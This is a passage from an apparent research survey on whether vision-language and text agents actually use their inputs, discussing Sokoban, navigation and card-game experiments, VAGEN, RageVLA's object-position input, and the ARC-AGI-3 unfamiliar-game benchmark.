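Text input can remove the need to recognise objects, but a model may still not use all the information in the text. In the Sokoban experiment, the input contained no scenery and listed every box and wall exactly. The models still failed, because they had memorised the action names. In Chu and colleagues' navigation task, accuracy before further training was 80.8% with text and 35.7% with images. After imitation training, it fell almost to zero with both.

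Images add their own difficulty. In the card game, accuracy depended heavily on whether the model read the cards correctly. Reinforcement learning improved its card reading, while longer imitation training made it worse.

*VAGEN* (2025) trains vision-language agents with reinforcement learning. In one format, the agent must describe the current state in words before it reasons and chooses an action. This description could help an experimenter separate recognition errors from decision errors, although an agent could describe the key's position correctly and still follow the lamp.

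*RageVLA* gives a robot policy the positions of objects as an extra input. Its developers also placed every object at random during training and reworded every instruction. They argue that the position input and the random placement are both needed, because a policy can learn the tasks without using the positions if objects never move, and must work out the positions from pixels if objects move but it receives only images. When the developers altered the positions supplied to the trained policy, its behaviour changed even in the original scenes, which shows that it was using them. The model has 0.21 billion parameters, a small number, but achieved the best *LIBERO-PRO* results among VLAs.

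### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

An agent can't succeed by remembering a scene if every game is new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests agents on unfamiliar interactive games in which they must work out the goal and the rules by acting.

Success on a new game does not show which features of the screen an agent relied on. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that, without any training, explores systematically and records the states it has reached. It solved a median of 30 of 52 levels in six preview games, far more than the language-model agents of the time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a scoring method that compares how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions, which should make long searches less rewarding.

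Testing whether the form of the input matters in these games would require running the same model on image and text versions of each game, with the same memory, tools and instructions.
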